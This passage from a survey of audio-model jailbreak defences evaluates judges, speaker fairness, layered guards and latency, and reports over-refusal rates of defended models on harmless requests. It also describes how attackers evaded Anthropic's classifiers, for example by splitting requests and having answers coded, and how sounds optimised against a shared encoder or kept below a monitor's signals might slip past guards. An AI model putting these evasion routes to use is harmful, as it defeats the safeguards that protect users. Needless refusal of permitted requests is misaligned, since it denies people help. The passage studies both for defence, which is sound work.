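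SARSteer's true benefit could be larger or smaller than reported. Lin and colleagues argue that it is, if anything, larger, because their judge overstates risk. But the judge's false alarms were refusals with added explanation. If the undefended model often answers this way and the steered model refuses more briefly, part of the measured improvement is only a change of style. The benefit is understated if the steered model produces more of these long refusals. The 500 answers included both conditions, so reporting the judge's errors separately for each would show which is true.

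Feng and colleagues came closer to this by having people check 20 answers for each combination of attack and defence. They also checked 100 answers to harmless requests for each defence and found good agreement on refusals (a kappa of 0.81). Peng and colleagues checked 180 answers and found almost perfect agreement with GPT-4o (0.97). Liao and colleagues report no such check for Llama Guard 3. A few missed unsafe answers would considerably change an unsafe rate as low as 0.8%, though their ranking of the defences may well be right.

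### What a credible test needs

The three studies that tell us most about specific audio defences each leave out several things a developer would want to know.

| Part of the test | AEGIS comparison | SARSteer tests | Ten-model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks absent from the defence's training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks designed for the defence | No | Not shown | No |
| Recorded human speech | No | No | No |
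| Harmless near-misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless refusals compared across accents or emotions | No | No | No |
| Time added to each answer | No | No | Yes |
| Judge checked by people | No | Yes | Yes |

Liao and colleagues left a whole benchmark out of training, which is a much better test than setting aside a few recordings of a familiar attack. It still doesn't fully test a defence against unfamiliar attacks, because different benchmarks can share source requests, synthetic voices and styles of attack. A stricter test would also use requests and voices that don't appear in the training data.

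Testing a defence requires harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, because general benchmarks miss over-refusal. With the safety prompt FSD, Qwen2-Audio refused only 2.6% of the questions in AirBench but 63.6% of Lin and colleagues' harmless near-copies of harmful requests. Safety prompts can also worsen the answers a model does give. Peng and colleagues found that the safety prompt AdaShield lowered accuracy by 6.3% on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions.

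Defences also need testing on recordings of real people. The human recordings in JALMBench gave results close to those for synthetic speech, but Peng and colleagues report this only for undefended models. A guard or an added signal might work differently on speech with hesitations, or speech recorded on a cheap microphone or in a noisy room. Other researchers can't reuse the JALMBench human recordings, because Peng and colleagues promised the speakers not to publish them. New recordings would need consent and ethical review, which partly explains why the field relies so much on synthetic voices.

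### Equal treatment of speakers

A defence could have a low average refusal rate and still refuse people with a particular accent far more often than others. Feng and colleagues suggest that safety may vary across groups of speakers, but they varied the voice only for harmful requests. All 100 harmless requests used the same synthetic voice, a middle-aged man speaking English with a neutral accent. Their tests therefore can't show whether a defence such as VoiceShield blocks more harmless requests from some groups, such as elderly or non-native speakers.

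Lin and colleagues tested SARSteer on 200 recordings: 50 with an altered accent, 50 with raised volume, 50 with laughter and 50 unaltered. They conclude that these features have little effect and that SARSteer protects the model consistently. But all of the requests were harmful, and the undefended model gave unsafe answers to only 3 of the 200, so a defence had almost nothing to improve. Even zero unsafe answers in 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

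As with changes of language, averages across models can hide large effects of accent. In JALMBench, a British accent left the average attack success rate unchanged at 22.1%, but it cut SALMONN's rate from 38.6% to 19.1% and raised Spirit LM's from 27.2% to 39.8%. Changing the synthetic voice while keeping an American accent raised Qwen2-Audio's rate from 7.3% to 15.4%. A defence could therefore look much better or worse depending on which synthetic voice is used to test it.

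A fairer test would have many speakers read the same harmless and harmful requests, and then compare both kinds of error for each group. Let $r_g$ be the share of harmless requests refused for group $g$ and $u_g$ the share of harmful ones that draw unsafe answers. The largest differences between groups,

$$\max_g r_g - \min_g r_g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_g u_g - \min_g u_g,$$

show whether the defence treats them alike. If a system refuses 10% of harmless requests from one group and 30% from another of the same size, the average is 20% and the difference is 20 points. Researchers should also measure how well the model understands each group, since a low unsafe rate may only mean that the model can't follow what they say.

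Emotion makes this harder because, as with preference training, the voice should change the answer to some requests and not others. Each test request needs a label showing whether the voice should change the answer. Otherwise a defence could be marked down for responding sensibly to distress.

Quality checks can also bias the results. Feng and colleagues used Whisper to check that their recordings were intelligible, and regenerated any that it transcribed too poorly. This keeps garbled speech out of the test, but may also remove the kinds of speech that automated systems transcribe poorly. Human listeners could judge whether a recording is unclear or just hard for Whisper to transcribe.

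### Measuring the delay

Response times are comparable only when the defences run on the same hardware with the same model. Preparation time is a separate measure. Lin and colleagues report 266 seconds for SARSteer and 1,145 for RRS, but a developer prepares a defence only once, while users experience any response delay in every answer.

Developers should also measure delay on mostly harmless requests, as in ordinary use, because a guard that blocks attacks early can look fast in a test full of attacks. For AEGIS, harmless requests that the gate wrongly flags may take longest, because the system can strengthen its intervention several times before it refuses. An average could hide these cases, so developers should also report the delay for the slowest 5% of harmless requests.

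## Combining defences in layers

No defence tested so far has stopped every kind of attack without affecting ordinary users. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend defence-in-depth in three parts. Input sanitisation would clean each recording before it reaches the encoder, using diffusion purification or a form of randomised smoothing. Privacy-preserving inference would separate the speaker's identity from the words, so that the model could answer without keeping a voiceprint. Safety evaluation would replace fixed test sets with automated attackers that try different accents, acoustic settings and strategies, and it would measure how much helpfulness a model loses when it is made safer.

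Evaluation finds weaknesses but doesn't block anything. The other two pillars, cleaning and anonymisation, both preserve the words, so a clearly spoken harmful request would pass through them. A system built only from these pillars would have one layer against optimised noise and none against persuasive wording. The list omits guard models, safety prompts, filters on the finished answer and limits on what an assistant can do. It also omits changes to the model's internals, which Luo and colleagues recommend elsewhere in the survey.

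### How the rates multiply

Suppose an attack has to pass $k$ layers. Layer $i$ misses a share $p_i$ of attacks and wrongly blocks a share $f_i$ of harmless requests. If the layers' errors are independent, then

$$\text{attacks that pass} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{harmless requests refused} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-f_i)$$

Three layers that each miss 20% of attacks and block 5% of harmless requests would together let through 0.8% of attacks and refuse 14% of harmless requests.

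Feng and colleagues did not test VoiceShield and the safety prompt together, but their separate results allow a rough calculation. Narrative framing succeeded 37.6% of the time without a defence, 16.2% with VoiceShield and 9.7% with the prompt. VoiceShield therefore let through 43% of the attacks that would have worked, and the prompt let through 26%. If these failures are independent, the success rate against both would be

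$$0.376 \times \frac{0.162}{0.376} \times \frac{0.097}{0.376} \approx 0.042$$

The models answered 82.9% of harmless requests without a defence, 69.3% with VoiceShield and 53.9% with the prompt. With both, the share refused would be

$$1 - 0.829 \times \frac{0.693}{0.829} \times \frac{0.539}{0.829} \approx 0.55$$

The last column of the table is a calculation, not a measurement.

| What the attacker changes | Safety prompt alone (measured) | Prompt and VoiceShield (calculated) |
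|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct request) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Meaning: known jailbreak wording | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| Meaning: narrative framing | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Meaning: request placed among harmless ones | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Manner of speaking, repeated sampling | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Waveform, repeated sampling | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Mean of the six rows | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 46.1% | 54.9% |

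Adding VoiceShield to the prompt would lower the mean attack success rate by 2.4 percentage points and raise the refusal rate by 8.8 points. That is a reduction of about 0.3 points in attack success for each added point of refusals, half of what either defence achieves alone. The prompt already stops most of the attacks that VoiceShield could catch, but it lets through about two-thirds of the answerable harmless requests, which VoiceShield can then block by mistake. An attacker would also use the best method available rather than an average one, and sampling different speaking styles would still work 9.4% of the time.

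The true figures depend on how much the two defences' errors overlap. If VoiceShield missed every narrative attack that got past the prompt, the attack success rate would stay at the prompt's 9.7%, and if it caught them all, the rate would fall to zero. Refusals of harmless requests would stay at 46% with complete overlap and rise to about 60% with none. A developer therefore wants layers that miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests.

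### Shared blind spots

Layers rarely fail independently. Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and that half of those misses are attacks neither could ever detect, such as requests in a language that neither supports. Let $s$ be the share of all attacks that no layer can detect and $q$ the share of the remaining attacks that each layer misses. With $k$ layers, the share that passes is

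$$s + (1-s)\,q^k$$

Here $s = 0.05$ and $q \approx 0.053$, so 5.3% of attacks pass both layers, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. A third layer with the same blind spot would lower the figure only to 5.0%.

Audio defences probably share several blind spots. Two text guards that read the same transcript both fail when the transcript is wrong. VoiceShield and several of the models it might protect use Whisper's encoder, so a sound optimised against that encoder could mislead both at once. Many guards are also trained on synthetic speech, which may leave them weak on the same kinds of real voice.

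Adding a layer can increase the risk or make another layer less effective. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, transcribing the recording first multiplied the rate of unsafe answers on JALMBench by 1.9. An anonymiser placed before AudioGuard could remove the sign that a child is speaking. Noise reduction applied after ALMGuard adds its signal might remove that signal. The formula for independent layers does not account for these effects, and only a test of the assembled system would reveal them.

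### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts weaken a layered system just as they weaken a single defence. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.03$ and $N = 20$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.46. To hold that chance to 5% over 20 attempts, the layers together could let through at most 0.26% of attempts. Over 600 attempts, the number of edited recordings used in one JALMBench attack, they could let through only about one in 11,700. Real attempts are not independent, so the true requirement is less strict, but the audio tests described so far give no reason to expect failure rates this low.

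Limiting the number of attempts is easier. Suppose that the operator suspends an account after three flagged requests and that the system flags half of the failed attempts. With $p = 0.03$, each attempt that ends in either a success or a flag is a success with probability $0.03/(0.03+0.485) \approx 0.058$. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the third flag is

$$1 - (1-0.058)^3 \approx 0.16$$

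That is about a third of the chance with 20 unrestricted attempts. An attacker with five accounts would raise the chance back to about 59%, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. Flags also need to expire. Otherwise, someone who makes 300 harmless requests a year, with a 1% false alarm rate, would expect to be suspended within about a year.

Counting flags won't detect an attacker who spreads a harmful request over many innocent-looking turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a monitor for text conversations that tracks how far the topic has drifted, how much sensitive detail has accumulated and whether the model is becoming more compliant. The monitor took 73 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor in an 8-turn conversation, but 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn one. It can run in the background and issue warnings. An attacker who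 knows the three signals may be able to keep them all low.

### Budgets for refusals and delay

An operator has to set a limit on wrongful refusals for the whole system and divide it among the layers. If the limit is 1% of harmless requests, split equally among four layers, each can refuse only about 0.25%. VoiceShield blocked about one in six answerable harmless requests in the ten-model test, so it alone would exceed the 1% limit many times over.

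One solution is to let a layer that uses little compute escalate the requests it flags instead of refusing them. Suppose a quick screen catches 99% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless requests, while a slower guard catches 95% and flags 1%. The table shows the results if their errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either one flags the request | 99.95% | 5.95% |
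| Refuse only if both flag it | 94.05% | 0.05% |

Refusing a request only when both the screen and the slow guard flag it gives up some protection but cuts refusals about a hundredfold. The slow guard runs only on requests the screen flags, about one in 20. The screen must therefore miss very little, because no later step catches what it misses.

Defences must also add little delay, because voice products can tolerate very little. *AVTR-1* (2026), which describes software for talking avatars, uses 1.09 seconds as the reference time for a voice agent to respond. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 takes between 1.12 and 2.33 seconds to produce audio, depending on how much it reasons, while live conversation benefits from delays below half a second. These figures are only roughly comparable, since *Voice Agents* (2026) warns that published delays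 are often measured between different points.

Delays add up when guards run one after another, but a guard can also run alongside the main model. On the *AVTR-1* latency budget, running in parallel would mean that VoiceShield adds no delay and AudioGuard, which takes 1.4 seconds, adds about 0.3 seconds.

Checks on the answer can overlap with generation too. *SentGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for written answers, gives formulas for this. Let $T$ be the time the model takes to write an answer of $N$ tokens at $v$ tokens a second, $M$ the number of chunks and $D$ the time for one check. Stopping to check each chunk takes $T + MD$. Checking each one while the model writes the next takes

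$$T + (M-1)\max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right) + D$$

If a 160-token answer is checked in 16 chunks at 36 milliseconds per check, pausing the model for each check adds 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model keeps writing adds only 36, provided that it writes fewer than about 278 tokens a second. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports faster checks, at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough to keep pace with the two text models it tested. A voice product should have even more time to check a written answer, because people speak much more slowly than these models write.

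### A possible system

The table combines the defences discussed so far into one design, which runs low-compute checks on every request and keeps compute-heavy or intrusive ones for requests that look suspicious.

| Where it acts | Protection | Threats it reduces | What can get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Safety training, checks on the origin of data and components | Plain harmful requests, known attacks, some backdoors | New attacks, backdoors with unknown triggers |
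| On the user's device | Isolating the user's speech, anonymising it where the task allows | Exposure of voiceprints and bystanders' conversations | Words that identify the speaker |
| Every request | A probe on the main model's activations | Harmful requests the model represents but would answer | Sounds optimised to keep the probe's score low |
| Flagged requests only | A larger guard, a strict safety prompt or steering | Jailbreak wording, harmful background sounds | Attacks in a shared blind spot |
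| The answer | A filter that runs slightly ahead of the voice | Dangerous instructions, however the attacker disguised the request | Answers that are harmful only in context |
| The assistant's tools | Permission limits and confirmation | Instructions from a stranger or a loudspeaker | Harm done by the answer itself |
| The account | A limit on flagged attempts | Repeated sampling | Attackers with many accounts |

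Cleaning is the hardest defence to place. Cleaning every recording would make the model worse for people in noisy rooms, but cleaning only flagged recordings would miss any optimised sound that had already evaded the probe. An operator mainly worried about optimised noise might accept the loss of quality, though most attackers can be more effective by changing their wording.

Permission limits cap the damage when other layers fail, but some threats remain even if every layer works as intended. A patient attacker may find a request that is harmful only because of a purpose the attacker never states. The model can still use what it infers from a voice when it answers an unrelated question, unless something removed that information first. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the layers outside its weights, and may also be able to undo its safety training.

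This design is untested. Feng and colleagues list pipelines of several guards among the defences they did not evaluate, and the other audio studies described above mostly measure one defence at a time. AEGIS comes closest to testing the design, because its gate decides when a separate set of adapters should intervene. The gate prevented most of the extra refusals, which supports escalation, but both parts read the same model's activations, so the result provides little evidence about combining independent defences.

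### Layered classifiers for text

Text models provide a better-tested precedent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer as the model writes it. The answer classifier was meant to stop many common jailbreaks, and the request classifier to stop attempts to get around the answer classifier. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests.

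*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes how attackers got past the earlier system. Some split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts that the model put back together. Others had the model answer in coded terms that meant nothing without the request. Each classifier received only half of the exchange, so an attack could look harmless in each half. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another to 49%.

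Anthropic's researchers then replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but took 50% more computation, so they put a smaller classifier in front to decide which exchanges needed the full check. In the final version, a linear probe on the main model's activations does that screening. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion operations.

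The probe averages its scores during training so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average over all 16 is −1.25, which still counts as harmless. When the running score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

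If the probe gives a score of 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2. The classifier's score reduces the suspicion indicated by the probe but does not cancel it.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. The two also ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did. This is direct evidence for choosing layers that work differently, and audio researchers could run the same check on any two of their defences.

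People then tried to break each system by getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table shows how many attacks got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Successful attacks | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
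| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier, and the system refused fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges. The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few successful attacks: one in 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the older one. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about one time in seven. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but their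 own version of that design refused only 0.073%.

No attack got the final system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Experts working outside the bounty programme did get the earlier two-stage system to do so, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a similar attempt might also succeed against the final version.

Even with these doubts, the text system has faced a much harder test than any audio defence, since people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. Its ideas should carry over to audio. A guard that receives both the recording and the answer could flag "Yes, that is suitable" as a bad reply when a violent video is playing behind the speech. OMNIGUARD and the gate in AEGIS already work much like the probe. The refusal rate is less likely to carry over, because the text system's classifiers cover a narrow group of dangers, while a general voice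 assistant has to handle fraud, self-harm, sexual content and much else.

### What voice providers disclose

Companies already use layers in their voice products. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system against risks such as identifying speakers and imitating voices. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system for voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. The system checks the user's input and the model's output throughout the conversation. When it detects a possible danger, it can redirect or interrupt the answer, play a spoken warning, show sources of help as text, or end the call.

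Alongside live checks, OpenAI monitors for repeated abuse and can make the service worse for people who persist, or take action against them. The voice models can't run code and have little access to tools of their own. They pass complex work to OpenAI's text models, which have their own safeguards.

The card does not show how well these layers work together. It gives no success rate for attacks on the complete system, no rate of wrongful interruptions and no figure for the delay the checks add. OpenAI's red team tested the models with the system-level protections switched off, which is a good way to find weaknesses in the safety training but does not measure the combined protection.

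The results for the models themselves are encouraging, with caveats. On difficult requests from real users about illegal activity, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safety, compared with 0.74 for the older voice model. However, OpenAI built this test around cases that the older models had handled poorly, which favours any newer model. On requests involving emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, down from 0.88 for the older model, though OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a later card for GPT-Live-1.1, so the protections may have changed since July 2026.

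Businesses that build on these models have to supply some of the layers themselves. OpenAI says in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) that its classifiers can halt conversations that break its rules on harmful content, and that developers can add further guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*, developers using the model can pass reasoning and tool calls to another company's text model. A developer who does so should not assume that OpenAI's safeguards cover the other model's actions, and will need to set permission limits for the tools that model can use.

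Google DeepMind (2026) describes evaluations and red teaming in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model for live voice and video. The company converted some of the benchmark prompts from text to audio. Tests with these prompts can show whether refusals carry over to speech, but they reveal less about the layers that respond to a speaker's age, tone or surroundings.
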